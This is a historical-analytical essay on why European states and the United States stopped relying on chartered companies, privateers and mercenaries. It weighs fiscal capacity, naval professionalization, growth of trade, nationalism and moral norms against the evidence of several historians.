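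For two hundred years the Hudson's Bay Company cost Britain very little. Charles II had asked it for two elks and two black beavers whenever the monarch visited its territory. The company gave Britain a barrier against French and later American expansion (p. 99).

By the 1860s the barrier looked weak. The Civil War had given the United States a large army and navy, and many Canadians thought the Americans wanted their land. In 1866 the Fenians, Irish nationalists in the United States, raided across the border, hoping to force Britain out of Ireland. Neither the company nor the Province of Canada could defend the prairies, and the British government did not want to pay to defend them (p. 104).

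The Hudson's Bay Company was willing to negotiate. It had wanted to be rid of its Red River settlement for decades, because governing the settlers reduced its profits from fur (p. 103). In 1869 the British colonial secretary arranged for it to receive £300,000 and one acre in every twenty opened for settlement, and to keep its trading posts. Britain guaranteed the loan Canada used to buy the land, and the company gave up its right to govern in 1870 (p. 104).

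This supports Thomson's claim that international politics mattered, and Phillips and Sharman agree that officials thought the company could not keep the territory out of American hands. But Britain feared losing land rather than having to answer for what the company had done. Attacks on the northern states from Canadian soil during the Civil War did create the second danger, but Thomson does not connect the company with them. The motive was closer to Britain's reason for banning privateers, since in both cases the government judged an arrangement by whether it helped or hindered a rival.

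The settlement also shows that a state can take away a company's powers without a confrontation, since the company sold responsibilities it disliked and kept the business it wanted.

### Were governments afraid of the companies?

Fear of private power is a government's worry that a private organisation could defy, rival or corrupt it at home. A government with this fear might take control of an organisation even if the organisation had obeyed every order and no foreign state had complained.

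Thomson finds it "remarkable" how little of this fear European states showed (p. 143). The English East India Company ruled most of India, and the Hudson's Bay Company at least nominally governed one-twelfth of the earth's land, but states made no early attempt to disarm them.

Her smaller cases include a 1683 mutiny at Bombay, in which the company's garrison locked up the deputy governor and began ruling the town in the king's name. The king sent a warship to make the mutineers surrender (p. 60). After British forces took Pondichéry from the French in 1761, the company demanded the town as its property. Army and navy officers refused to hand it over, so the company threatened to stop feeding the king's troops or the French prisoners, and the government gave way (p. 65).

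Srivastava disagrees that the state was so relaxed. She examined records of all 16,740 meetings of the English company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, looking for claims about the company's rights. At first the company treated its authority as delegated by the Crown. After conquering Bengal, she argues, it increasingly claimed that authority as its own. Peace negotiations encouraged this, because its officials had to tell Indian and European powers exactly what the company ruled and by what right. British politicians then saw the company as a rival sovereign in their own capital and insisted that all authority came from the state.

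Her best evidence is Hastings's impeachment. He had claimed that the company's rights over Benares, in northern India, came from Mughal law and not from any act of Parliament. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, told the House of Lords that no government had ever meant to delegate absolute power of this kind. The trial began in 1788, and the Lords acquitted Hastings seven years later.

The meeting records are weaker evidence of what frightened the government. Between 1750 and 1775, the directors discussed the company's sovereign rights most often in 1773, when they were fighting North's bill, so their bolder language may have been a result of Parliament's intervention as well as a cause of it. They also continued to base their claims on the charter. And the government lent the company more than a million pounds and let it keep its army, which by 1800 was larger than England's own. It would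 hardly have done this if it had seen the company as a dangerous rival.

Srivastava also quotes a parliamentary complaint from the early 1800s that such a company could endanger "the stability of the state". The complaint was conditional, so it doesn't contradict Thomson, though it first appears to. It said the company would be dangerous if its wealth were not so far away. An army in Bengal was about five months' sail from London, and Parliament thought this distance removed most of the risk.

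Rulers were quicker to act against a company that threatened them at home. The Virginia Company had no army comparable to the East India Company's, but its leaders wanted to give the colony a freer government than England's. James I imprisoned the head of the company after his advisers read its proposed charter of 1621. The company then rejected the king's candidates for treasurer, and in 1624 he revoked its existing charter (Thomson, p. 98). This is a clear exception to Thomson's finding, although James feared the company's politics rather than its weapons.

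Money could also make a company dangerous at home. Ghulam Husain Khan, an Indian historian who had worked for the English company, wrote in the 1780s that it had the king in its power and dominated Parliament, as Armitage recounts. He exaggerated, but some members of Parliament did take the company's bribes (p. 99). In the seventeenth century, many of its critics had worried instead that the company strengthened the king. The Crown sold monopolies to raise money that Parliament could not control, so members who attacked the company were often trying to weaken the king.

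## Fiscal capacity, professional navies and the growth of trade

Governments may have licensed private force because they had no better alternative, and stopped once they had one, whether or not foreigners complained. Their revenues may have grown until they could pay for their own forces, or their navies may have become better than privateers at fighting at sea. Merchants may also have lost interest in raiding because ordinary trade paid better. In the earlier inequality, each of these changes lowers V, the value of private force over the state's own best alternative.

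All of this happened in Britain during the eighteenth century, which makes the causes hard to separate. They also reinforced one another, since taxes on trade paid for the warships that protected it.

### Paying for public forces

Fiscal capacity is a state's ability to raise taxes and loans, and so to pay for its own forces. If governments licensed privateers because they could not afford enough warships, they should have licensed fewer as their revenues grew.

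The sociologist Charles Tilly compared rulers to racketeers to explain how they acquired this ability. They fought wars, built tax systems to pay for them and used the resulting power against their rivals. Thomson and Mabee both quote his remark that as a government comes closer to monopolising force, its offer of protection becomes more credible and harder to resist. Merchants had long paid for their own protection by arming their ships, buying insurance or paying off the rulers of North Africa. In Mabee's account, they eventually accepted the state's protection and let the state tax and regulate them in return.

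England and France fit the fiscal explanation fairly well at the start of the period, since the state with weaker naval finances relied more on privateers. Citing John Brewer and other historians of war finance, Mabee says that access to credit after 1688 was crucial to English naval power. France had a less developed capital market and could not afford to maintain a large battle fleet in the wars of 1689 to 1713. It turned to raiding after a disappointing naval campaign in the early 1690s. The military engineer Vauban argued for raiding in a memorandum of 1695, on the grounds that the English and Dutch depended on overseas trade to pay for the war.

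The end of the period fits too. Ross, in *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic* (2012), reports that Britain could raise up to about a fifth of its gross domestic product in taxes during the Napoleonic Wars and could also borrow heavily. This money paid for a fleet of about 600 ships while British privateering was declining.

Between the 1690s and the American Revolutionary War, Britain became much better at paying for a navy but also used far more privateers, which is a problem for the fiscal explanation. In the war of 1689 to 1697, the English navy averaged about 40,000 men, and about 400 English ships took out privateering commissions. By the American Revolutionary War, the navy had 70,000 men, and the number of privateering vessels had risen to almost 2,700.

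The table gives figures from Hillmann and Gathmann for the later wars. The registers do not consistently distinguish specialised raiders from armed traders, so the split between the two is an estimate based on each ship's tonnage and crew.

| War | Men in the Royal Navy (yearly average) | Privateering vessels | Specialised raiders among them | Privateering vessels as a share of the merchant fleet | Prizes per privateering vessel |
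|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1739–48 | 48,500 | 1,191 | 377 | 16.5% | 0.34 |
| 1756–63 | 70,200 | 1,679 | 478 | 23.3% | 0.23 |
| 1775–83 | 70,200 | 2,676 | 805 | 35.5% | 0.49 |
| 1793–1802 | 104,800 | 1,795 | 216 | 17.9% | 0.12 |
| 1803–15 | 123,600 | 1,810 | 175 | 8.9% | 0.10 |

A defender of the fiscal explanation could reply that Britain still needed help because the cost of war was growing even faster than revenue. That is possible, but the explanation would then depend on the gap between what a state needs and what it can afford, and we can't predict from rising revenue alone when that gap will close.

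Britain kept issuing commissions even when its navy was at its largest, granting more than 10,000 between 1793 and 1815. This number overstates the amount of privateering, because each commission listed the enemies whose ships the holder could seize, and owners needed a new one whenever Britain gained another enemy. Still, the government was clearly willing to license anyone who wanted to go. Even if it no longer needed privateers, they were cheap, so it had no obvious reason to refuse their help.

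The fiscal explanation also doesn't easily account for why states stopped hiring foreign soldiers. A richer government could lease more regiments, and Britain was still hiring foreign troops in 1854. The explanation fits chartered companies better, since their home governments could not at first afford to replace them.

### What a state can control and what it chooses to control

Thomson accepts that states became more powerful, but she argues that this explains only how much they could control (p. 145), not which activities they chose to control. She therefore treats physical power as secondary and asks why states began to claim authority over private violence.

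One of her own cases illustrates the difference. In January 1854 the American secretary of war, Jefferson Davis, put General John Wool in command of the Pacific coast, with orders to help stop armed expeditions against friendly countries. Wool prevented a ship full of recruits from leaving San Francisco for Mexico. He also persuaded the district attorney to indict the Mexican consul, who had helped enlist the men for what Mexico considered a defensive colony. Davis reprimanded Wool for exceeding his authority, and efforts to stop expeditions from San Francisco ended (p. 134). The army was able to stop the ship, but the government did not want the policy enough to support the general who enforced it.

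The order in which states acted also supports Thomson's reply. Switzerland and the United States restricted foreign enlistment early, while France, Spain and Prussia, which had larger bureaucracies, did not lead (p. 148). If growing power had caused states to claim this authority, the strongest states should have claimed it first.

But her account of the filibusters gives power a larger role than her general argument allows. She lists several reasons why their expeditions ended, including the abolition of slavery, which removed a major motive for Southern expansion. She calls the growth of the central government's authority and power "most important" (p. 142). Before the Civil War, local officials often obstructed federal policy and juries refused to convict. The war left the federal government with a bigger army and bureaucracy and the individual states with less autonomy. The expeditions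 ceased after 1860 (p. 145). The United States had banned them in 1794, so the later growth of federal power explains why they ended in practice better than it explains the ban.

Thomson's reply also misses part of the fiscal explanation. She mainly considers a state's capacity to restrain private people, but its capacity to do without them can also change what a government chooses. A king with no warships has a reason to license privateers that a king with 600 warships does not, because the second king can use his navy instead. They may therefore choose differently even if both are equally able to stop their subjects from raiding.

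### Work that privateers would not do

Naval professionalization is the growth of a permanent, state-owned navy with career officers and regular discipline. It could have displaced privateers because such a navy did their work better, or because it competed with them for the same sailors and prizes.

Ross divides naval work into four tasks: helping to invade the enemy, defending against invasion, protecting one's own trade and damaging the enemy's. A public navy could do all four. Privateers specialised almost entirely in damaging enemy trade, because only that task earned them money. Owners had little reason to pay for a ship that spent months escorting other people's cargo or watching an empty harbour.

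Governments could in theory have paid private ships to do the other work, but they generally didn't. Ross takes his explanation from the economist Alexander Tabarrok, who compares privateering to piecework. An employer can pay by the piece when the pieces are easy to count, as captured ships were. It is much harder to set a price for an invasion that never happened or a convoy that nobody attacked. A government can order naval officers to do such work, and change the orders when circumstances change.

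The early United States is a useful comparison because it fought several naval wars within about twenty years and relied on privateers in only some of them.

- In 1794 Congress authorised six warships to deal with raiders from North Africa. The North African states had few merchant ships worth capturing, so privateers would have made little money. American merchants wanted escorts.
- In the undeclared war with France that began in 1798, Congress authorised privateers as well as naval action. Britain had already greatly weakened the French merchant fleet, and American privateers captured no French ships. The navy did the fighting and escorted American traders.
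- In 1812 the United States had 16 warships and Britain had more than 650, of which 98 were in American waters. Britain also had more than 20,000 merchant ships to attack. American owners rushed to obtain commissions.

Fiscal capacity helps explain these choices, since Congress could afford a navy big enough for the first two opponents but not the third. The supply of targets also mattered, because a poor government could not count on privateers if the enemy had nothing for them to steal.

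Navies had the least clear advantage over privateers in commerce raiding. In 1812 the American warship *Constitution* burned several of its prizes to avoid giving up part of its crew to sail them home. Privateers seldom did this, because they needed to sell what they caught. But naval captains had private motives too. William Henry Allen of the *Argus* had orders to destroy enemy ships but tried to take them as prizes instead, which weakened his crew and contributed to his defeat. A British captain, Philip Broke, weakened the blockade of Boston to tempt an American frigate into a duel. Ross considers Broke's famous victory militarily insignificant. Professional discipline made captains less likely to pursue their own ends, but some still did.

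The argument that navies did the work better also can't explain by itself why states stopped using privateers in the nineteenth century, because privateers had never been much use for convoys or blockades. Something else must have changed, and one possibility is that governments came to value those tasks more. In 1707 Parliament legislated for warships to protect trade, and Mabee sees the English attention to convoys in these years as the beginning of the distinction between public and private protection. Yet British privateering flourished for most of the following century.

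Professionalization had already ended a different kind of private naval service. Medieval and early modern governments paid merchant ships to fight as warships. According to Ross, this practice died out in the 1660s because ordinary merchant ships could no longer match vessels built for battle. The public navy replaced these hired ships, which did the same job, but privateers survived because their job was different.

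Tabarrok's *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers* (2007) attributes the disuse of American privateers to the federal government, which made their performance hard to monitor. This fits his comparison with piecework, because paying by results works only if someone can check the results. If he is right, American privateering declined partly because the government spoiled incentives that had worked, rather than because warships had made it obsolete, as the usual account holds.

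### Competition for sailors and prizes

Privateers took many of the seamen the navy wanted. The historian David Starkey examined three wartime years, 1744, 1757 and 1781, and found that privateers employed between 11 and 14 percent of Britain's maritime workforce. A sailor on a privateer knew how long the cruise would last and could leave when it ended. He might also get a larger share of any prize than he would in the navy, which had to use press gangs to fill its ships. During the Seven Years' War the government required a third of every privateer's crew to be landsmen, probably in part to leave more of the experienced seamen for the navy.

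If this competition ended British privateering, the navy's need for men should have become more pressing as privateering declined. Instead, the navy's demand for men was lowest relative to the civilian fleet when privateering was weakest. Hillmann and Gathmann find that the navy had 2.12 men for every man on merchant ships and privateers in the Seven Years' War, 1.71 in the American Revolutionary War, 1.96 in the war of 1793 to 1802 and only 1.12 in the Napoleonic Wars. The navy had grown enormously, but the merchant fleet had grown too.

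These figures show how many men the navy obtained, not how many it wanted, so they can't rule out a worsening shortage of sailors as the main cause, though they make it unlikely. Hillmann and Gathmann also find little evidence that naval officers persuaded the government to restrict privateers severely enough to make privateering unprofitable.

Competition for prizes is harder to assess. More warships meant more captains looking for the same enemy merchantmen, and British privateers became less common as the navy grew. But there are no consistent records comparing how many prizes the navy and privateers took over the whole period, so we can't say how many of the navy's captures would otherwise have gone to privateers.

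### Merchants who preferred to trade

Explanations based on the state's finances and warships leave out the people who paid for privateers. A merchant who sent a ship raiding gave up the profit it could have made carrying cargo. As that profit rose, raiding became less attractive, even if the government still wanted privateers and they were as effective as ever.

Hillmann and Gathmann tested this with 2,483 records, taking every tenth entry from the registers of letters of marque granted in Britain. They matched these with the prize courts' judgments and added figures for prize values, British and French trade, and the size of the main navies. A commission doesn't prove that the ship sailed, so the registers are better evidence of how many owners wanted to go raiding than of how many cruises took place.

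The owners gave up privateering even though it was useful. Hillmann and Gathmann estimate that British privateers captured about a fifth of French merchant ships in the wars between 1689 and 1783. The figure is rough because they had to infer the size of the French fleet from the port of Nantes.

The returns from privateering fell sharply after 1783. Hillmann and Gathmann put the chance of taking a prize at 50 percent in the American Revolutionary War and 10 percent in the Napoleonic Wars. These percentages are actually the number of prizes per privateering vessel. One ship could take several prizes, and in the 1690s there were more prizes than privateers.

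Starting the comparison with the American war also favours the argument. In the Seven Years' War there was only about one prize for every four vessels, yet privateering was popular. The typical prize was then worth over £12,000, compared with about £2,700 in the Napoleonic Wars, after adjusting for prices. Owners cared about the likely revenue, which combined the chance of a capture with its value. Hillmann and Gathmann's 2010 draft gives two inconsistent sets of figures for this revenue, but in both it fell by more than 90 percent from its peak.

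The yearly value of British foreign trade roughly quadrupled between 1783 and 1815. French trade had been catching up for most of the century, and by 1784 Britain had only 45 percent of the two countries' combined total, but by 1800 its share was over 80 percent. British merchants therefore had more cargo of their own to carry and fewer French cargoes to capture. Raiding also required large crews, and seamen's monthly wages on armed traders more than doubled between the Seven Years' War and the wars after 1793.

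The same change appears in the careers of individual merchants. Hillmann and Gathmann traced 111 leading Bristol merchants who dealt in sugar, tobacco or slaves. Among those who began trading before 1780, 83 percent also invested in privateers, compared with 60 percent of those who began later. The later group contains only fifteen people, so its percentage is not very reliable, but the share also fell among 505 investors in Bristol's slave trade, from 44 percent to about 30 percent. Many of the earlier merchants dropped privateering and kept trading, which was more profitable. They were not giving up violence, since much of this trade was in slaves or the goods slaves produced.

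The number of specialised raiders fell by 78 percent between the American war and the Napoleonic Wars, but the number of armed traders with letters of marque fell by only 13 percent. Many owners of armed traders may have had little interest in prizes. During the Napoleonic Wars, a ship with a letter of marque did not have to sail in a convoy, so it could leave when it liked and perhaps reach the market before its competitors.

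### Separating trade from the navy

Because the navy and trade were growing at the same time, Hillmann and Gathmann used a regression to separate their effects on privateering. A regression estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once. For each year, they compared the number of privateering licences in their sample with the value of British trade, the value of French trade and the number of ships in the Royal Navy. They also allowed for enemy navies, long-term trends, the previous year's privateering and how much of the year Britain was at war.

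In the sample, an extra £1 million of British trade was associated with about 0.46 fewer licences, and each additional British warship with 0.24 fewer. An extra £1 million of French trade was associated with about two more licences, presumably because it meant more targets. The sample is a tenth of the total, so the effects for the whole country would be about ten times as large.

The draft uses these results to calculate how much each factor contributed to the decline after 1783. Its introduction says that better trading opportunities and lower gains from raiding account for more than 60 percent, but the detailed calculation gives 54 percent, of which 34 points come from the growth of British trade and about 20 from the fall in French trade. It attributes another 16 percent to the growth of the navy.

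These percentages seem to come from an error. Multiplying the draft's estimate for British trade by the growth in that trade gives about 34 fewer licences, not 34 percent, and elsewhere the draft treats the same estimate as a number of licences. Adding the effect of French trade brings the predicted fall to about 54 licences, which is more than the entire decline the draft reports, from 80 to 40.

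This result may be excessive partly because the calculation uses averages for privateering but single years for trade. It compares trade in 1783, at the end of a damaging war, with trade in 1815, after decades of growth. The exact shares are therefore not very reliable. The ranking is more reliable, because the estimated effect of trade is more than three times that of the navy on either reading.

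Even so, the comparison probably understates how much the navy strengthened. It measures naval strength by the number of ships, which rose by about a fifth between 1783 and 1815, while the average number of men rose by three-quarters between the wars of 1775–83 and 1803–15. Counting ships also leaves out improvements in officers, discipline and tactics, which are what historians usually mean by professionalization.

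The navy also affected both kinds of trade. French commerce shrank partly because of revolution at home and the loss of trade with Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), and partly because British warships captured French merchant ships and drove others from the sea. In the regression, the resulting shortage of French targets counts as an effect of trade.

Hillmann and Gathmann credit the navy with helping to make British trade safer, and they test this with slave ship records. Between 1784 and 1815, enemies captured or sank fewer British slave ships when the navy was larger. They estimate that ten more warships reduced the risk by 6.3 percent. They find no such relationship before 1749. As a check, they looked at ships lost to storms, which no navy could prevent, and found that these losses were unrelated to the navy's size. The navy therefore seems to have discouraged privateering partly by making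 trade a safer alternative for shipowners.

They also argue for putting trade first on the grounds that a better navy would have driven away the armed traders as well as the specialised raiders, yet only the raiders left. Growing trade explains this, since armed traders still earned money from cargo. But competition with the navy would have had a similar effect, because raiders lived on prizes and would have suffered most from any rival who took prizes first.

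In the abstract of their 2011 article, Hillmann and Gathmann conclude more cautiously that the decline had as much to do with the growing maritime economy as with Britain's naval power. This claim is easier to defend than a precise estimate of how much each contributed.

### What British records cannot show

Hillmann and Gathmann's figures cover ships from the British Isles and leave out privateers licensed in the colonies. They also end in 1815, so they don't show whether any British merchant would have wanted a commission in 1854, when the government decided not to offer one. Owners might have been eager, given that Russia had merchant ships to capture and Britain had a powerful ally. If so, Britain fought the Crimean War without privateers because of a government decision that the growth of trade doesn't explain.

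A single country also can't show whether growing trade ended privateering in general. In an earlier paper, *Commerce and Crime*, Gathmann and Hillmann used French as well as British evidence to study when governments promote privateering. Britain is an unusual case because it had both the fastest-growing trade and the strongest navy. A country with plenty of trade and a weak navy would help to separate the effects of trade from those of naval strength.

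The United States in 1812 was such a country, and many of its merchants turned to privateering. This is consistent with the idea that owners followed profits. Ross finds that Baltimore merchants took out the most commissions in July 1812, before British merchant ships had begun to take precautions. Commissions rose again in the winters, when bad weather made it harder for the Royal Navy to watch the coast. But once war made ordinary trade dangerous, the large merchant fleet supplied the ships and sailors for privateering rather than keeping Americans out of it.

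So the growth of trade discouraged privateering only where merchants could keep trading during a war. Britain's navy made that possible for British merchants. In a blockaded country, merchants who had preferred peaceful trade might quickly turn to privateering, because their ships and crews would otherwise be idle.

Fiscal weakness and strategic need were not always enough to sustain privateering. The Confederacy had little navy of its own, so both favoured licensing privateers, yet most of its early attempts lost money, according to Sea History (1991). European ports were closed to the privateers, so they needed to bring their prizes home, which the Union blockade prevented. Shipowners soon turned to running goods through the blockade, which paid better. Smuggling gave them an alternative to raiding, much as ordinary trade had done in Britain.

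### Keeping a right that nobody used

These causes explain well why privateering fell into disuse, particularly in Britain, but they are much less successful in explaining why governments gave up the right to license it. A government loses almost nothing by keeping a right that few shipowners want to use, and the right might be useful in an emergency. Britain kept it until the bargain of 1856.

Money, warships and trade affected that bargain mainly because countries had acquired them unevenly. A general rise in wealth and naval power would not necessarily have led to a treaty.

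The United States shows most clearly that a state could stop using privateers while keeping the right to license them. Crawford finds that Congress had not expected to use privateers again since at least the First World War and was not reluctant to give up the power. It held out until 1961 because the agreements on offer did not meet Marcy's old condition about private property at sea. American leaders still wanted something in exchange for the right, though it had lost its military value long before.

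## Nationalism, citizenship and the moral objection to fighting for pay

Money, warships and trade affected what a government could gain from private force, but beliefs about who ought to fight may also have mattered. Three of these beliefs are easy to confuse. Nationalists thought citizens fought better than hired foreigners, or owed military service to their own state and no other. Believers in popular sovereignty thought a state draws its authority from its citizens, which makes it harder for the state to disclaim responsibility for what they do abroad. The moral objection is that killing for money is wrong.

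An American who joined a French privateer in 1793 purely out of love for the French Revolution would have offended a nationalist, because he was serving a country other than his own, but not someone who objected only to killing for money. Popular sovereignty would have given Britain more reason to blame the United States for what he did. A nationalist would have had no objection to an American who raided British ships in 1812 purely for profit, though someone opposed to killing for money would have.

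### Did citizens fight better?

In 1993, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that the first mass army depended on a political revolution, whose ideology taught the French that they were equal members of one community (quoted in the encyclopedia article *War and Nationalism*, 2015). If such soldiers fought better than mercenaries, other states had to copy France or risk defeat.

Deborah Avant, in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000), doubts that French victories showed citizen soldiers to be superior. Her main case is Prussia, because other countries later copied its army. Eighteenth-century Prussian captains often sent native conscripts home on leave and kept the foreigners under arms. In 1806 Napoleon's army crushed Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt, and reformers credited the French victory to citizen soldiers. But at Auerstedt nearly 50,000 Prussians had faced about 26,000 French.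 Prussia's commander was too cautious, its princes insisted on separate commands, and its king considered himself too enlightened to use spies. Better generals alone might have fixed these problems.

Other evidence counts against the view that citizens made better soldiers. The French revolutionaries had hoped for volunteers but got too few, so they turned to conscription. Napoleon took troops from the Netherlands, Westphalia and Naples. Britain fought well against him in Spain and Portugal while employing many foreign soldiers. France, the pioneer of the citizen army, founded its Foreign Legion in 1831.

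*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, which covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, finds little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilised. It attributes the growth of armies to railways, which allowed states to move and supply far larger forces. Railways can't explain why Prussia stopped recruiting foreigners in 1813, before it had any, but they may help explain why the change lasted, since recruiters abroad would have struggled to fill an army of several hundred thousand.

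### Defeat and divided elites

Avant's own explanation is that states changed their armies when a military shock had discredited the old system and the ruling coalition was divided, or at least had few common interests, on military questions. Her six cases fit this pattern:

| Case | Recent shock | Divided coalition? | Reform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France before and during the Revolution | Defeat in the Seven Years' War | Yes | Yes |
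| Prussia before 1806 | None | Yes | Plans only |
| Prussia after 1806 | Defeat by France | Yes | Yes |
| Britain after the American Revolutionary War | Defeat in America | No | Little |
| Britain after 1815 | None | No | No |
| Britain around 1870 | Failures in the Crimea, revolt in India | Yes | Yes |

In Prussia, officers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst had worked out their reforms before Napoleon defeated the country. Conservative officers wanted to punish incompetent commanders and make the army more professional, but they feared that arming citizens would weaken the king and the aristocracy. The king nevertheless put reformers on the commission that investigated the defeat. The reformers' interpretation of it gained prestige when Prussia helped defeat Napoleon, and Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870–71 made its army the model for Europe.

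In Britain, by contrast, officers bought their commissions, and both Parliament and the officers liked this system. Parliament trusted men of property not to help the Crown against it. Purchase survived the loss of the American colonies and ended only with the reforms of the early 1870s, which also removed the last of the Crown's separate control over the army.

The pattern is weaker than it looks, because Avant studied only three countries and judged in hindsight how divided their elites were. Britain also won the Crimean War and suppressed the Indian revolt, and if embarrassing victories like these count as shocks, most states will experience shocks often.

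Her evidence still supports the nationalist explanation in one way, because Prussian reformers believed that citizens would fight harder, and a belief can change policy even if it is false. Whether the reformers' policy was adopted depended on who had lost a war and who was then in a position to explain the defeat.

### Hiring foreigners and letting citizens go

A state could help end the use of mercenaries by no longer hiring foreigners or by stopping its own people from serving abroad. Thomson's argument is mainly about the second, since a government is more likely to be held responsible for its own people than for foreign recruits.

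If bans on foreign service had ended the trade by cutting off the supply, governments would have tried to hire foreigners and failed, but Avant finds little evidence of this. She also notes that France and Prussia restricted the recruitment of foreigners before they restricted their own citizens' service abroad. This weakens Thomson's claim that legalistic states such as Britain, Switzerland and the United States led the way, rather than bureaucratic ones such as France and Prussia (p. 148). Thomson's claim fits the bans on serving abroad, but Prussia stopped hiring foreigners four decades before the Crimean War, during which Britain was still recruiting them.

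The timing of the early laws is a weakness in the nationalist explanation. If governments restricted foreign service because they needed their citizens for mass armies, states with conscription should have acted first. But the United States and Britain passed their early laws in 1794 and 1819, when neither had a conscript army. Britain's 1870 restriction also left British subjects free to join many foreign armies in peacetime, although Avant describes it as a blanket restriction.

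Fear of offending foreign governments could discourage hiring too. According to Avant, Conservatives in the 1854 debate warned that recruiting in Europe would annoy other countries, make it harder to find allies and make Britain look desperate. Liberals replied that Britain had always used foreign soldiers and that raising more men at home would disrupt the labour market. The government hired the men despite the Conservatives' objections.

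### Patriots for profit

Nationalism is a poor explanation for the end of privateering. Privateersmen usually fought for their own country, and Americans often celebrated American privateersmen as patriots. Nationalists had more reason to object to men who sailed under a foreign commission, as Baltimore's captains did. But a ban on serving foreign states would have answered that objection without affecting a country's own privateers.

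Most of the English East India Company's soldiers were Indians. After the British government took over in 1858, it reorganised the army but kept Indian soldiers, even though the revolt had begun among them. If it had taken over because it thought that only Britons should fight for Britain, it would have replaced them. The earlier claim that British subjects could acquire territory only for the nation sounds more nationalist, but it concerned who owned Bengal, not who should fight.

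Governments that needed foreign troops could also decide that those troops belonged to the nation. Casiraghi's *Crack Troops or Bloody Killers?* examines how British and Italian politicians talked about mercenaries. In 1901 a member of the House of Commons condemned the African troops fighting for Britain in Somaliland as mercenaries with almost animal instincts. He praised the Indian troops Britain had used in China, because they had been under British rule long enough to be proud to fight for it. Viscount Cranborne did not use citizenship as the test either, answering that the Africans were mercenaries only in the sense that they took pay, as British soldiers did.

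### Why a republic might have to answer for its citizens

Thomson uses popular sovereignty to explain when it became harder for governments to deny responsibility for private violence. She says all the practices other than piracy, which is a possible exception, ended after the American and French revolutions (p. 148). A king could commission a subject as a privateer, treat him as a pirate a year later, and then pardon him and commission him again. A citizen had more permanent rights and duties. She argues that once citizens were supposedly the source of the state's authority, the state could no longer disclaim their violence abroad.

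Avant criticises Thomson's account of Prussia but states this step clearly. If citizens represent the state, foreigners have more reason to treat citizens' actions as evidence of state policy. In the inequality used earlier, this raises r, the chance that another state will hold a government responsible for an incident. Popular sovereignty is therefore part of the accountability argument rather than a rival to it. It would explain why a demand that rulers had made for centuries became harder to refuse.

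The history only partly supports this, because foreigners also held monarchies responsible. Frederick the Great held Britain responsible, and the United States later did the same over the *Alabama*.

The rule that states adopted also fits popular sovereignty badly, because it followed territory rather than citizenship. If a state must answer for people because they are its citizens, its responsibility should follow them abroad. The rule seems to reflect what a government can police more than whom it represents. A Frenchman who armed a privateer in Charleston caused trouble for the United States, although he had no share in American sovereignty, while an American who enlisted in France did not break the law of 1794.

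Popular sovereignty explains the end of privateering worst of all. Russia, Austria and Turkey, none of which was governed by its people, accepted the ban in 1856. The United States refused, and Marcy's warning that large navies endangered liberty was itself a republican argument. The idea also does little to explain what happened to the chartered companies. Parliament claimed their powers for the state, but the disputes were mostly about revenue, territory and who would govern.

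Popular government could make private violence harder to stop, as Gideon Henfield's acquittal showed. But his case supports Thomson's more modest point that republics needed settled law. A king could reverse his policy on a privateer by proclamation, while Washington's government needed a statute that a jury would enforce. This may explain why restrictions took the form of permanent laws, whatever the government's motive.

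### Did anyone say it was wrong?

Thomson denies that moral disapproval started the process. "Nobody said that nonstate violence was wrong so it should be eliminated," she writes (p. 152). In her account, diplomacy ended private violence first, and states came to think only afterwards that they ought to keep it from returning.

Sarah Percy, in *Mercenaries* (2007), argues that a moral norm restricted the use of mercenaries. Under this norm, mercenaries are objectionable because they use force outside the control of a legitimate authority and fight for money rather than for a cause they share. Percy finds essentially the same objection from the Middle Ages to the present. She identifies two shifts away from mercenaries, one between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries and another in the nineteenth.

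A moral objection that stayed the same for seven centuries cannot by itself explain why states changed their practice in the nineteenth. But its two parts, one about control over the soldiers and the other about their lack of a stake in the cause, may have mattered at different times. The objection about control hardly applied to a regiment from Hesse-Cassel, which one state owned and another directed. Its soldiers still had no stake in the hirer's cause, and that may have seemed more shameful once states could use citizen soldiers instead. If so, nationalism strengthened an old moral objection.

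Casiraghi provides the best test of whether politicians made such complaints. He read every reference to mercenaries he could find in British parliamentary debates from 1805 and Italian ones from 1861. He found 1,007 up to 1991, and about two-thirds were hostile. More than half of the hostile ones included a moral attack. In the 1854 debate, for example, one member of the Commons said that corrupt governments and national demoralisation followed wherever mercenaries went. Taken literally, Thomson's remark is wrong about mercenaries, though she could still be right that nobody campaigned against private violence as a whole.

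The count probably overstates moral hostility, because searching for "mercenary" finds more critics than defenders. The word was already an insult, and people who approved of foreign troops often avoided it. In 1899 one MP said that calling local men mercenaries was a contradiction in terms if they were keeping the peace in their own country.

It also misses many arguments about neutrality. Casiraghi finds only five British references to a conflict between mercenaries and neutrality in the century before the First World War, all from the 1830s. Yet ministers had made neutrality central to the debates of 1819 and 1823. They could warn, without using the word "mercenary", that a Briton in Bolívar's army might cause a war. The figures therefore can't show that moral objections carried more weight than diplomatic ones.

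Some of the complaints that count as moral were also practical. The largest group of these complaints in Britain concerned mercenaries' disloyalty and lack of honour, and a ruler could worry about disloyalty without thinking it wrong to fight for pay. Fitzsimmons (2009), in *A Rational-constructivist Explanation for the Evolution and Decline of the Norm against Mercenarism*, shows that Niccolò Machiavelli, the most famous critic of mercenaries, attacked them mainly for being useless. One of his examples was the army that Milan hired against Venice in 1448. It defeated the Venetians, then joined them and attacked Milan.

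### Words without restraint

Moral attacks often failed to change what governments did. Italian politicians called Eritrean soldiers disloyal and wretched while their army recruited more of them. Casiraghi's *Weak, Politicized, Absent* (2021) concludes that a moral norm against such hiring existed between 1805 and 1945 but was too weak to restrain states consistently. He thinks governments' efforts to hide or excuse the hiring are signs of this norm, since they would not have needed to excuse a practice that everyone accepted.

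Liu and Kinsey (2018), in *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm*, are more sceptical. They trace the restrictions on mercenaries to more basic norms, including neutrality and freedom of movement, and find that policymakers were broadly indifferent to mercenaries in several important periods, including the Crimean War. That indifference can be reconciled with the angry speeches of 1854, when Lord Derby, the opposition leader, called the hiring of mercenaries a sure sign of national decline. Opposition speakers risked little by denouncing the policy, while ministers still had to find soldiers.

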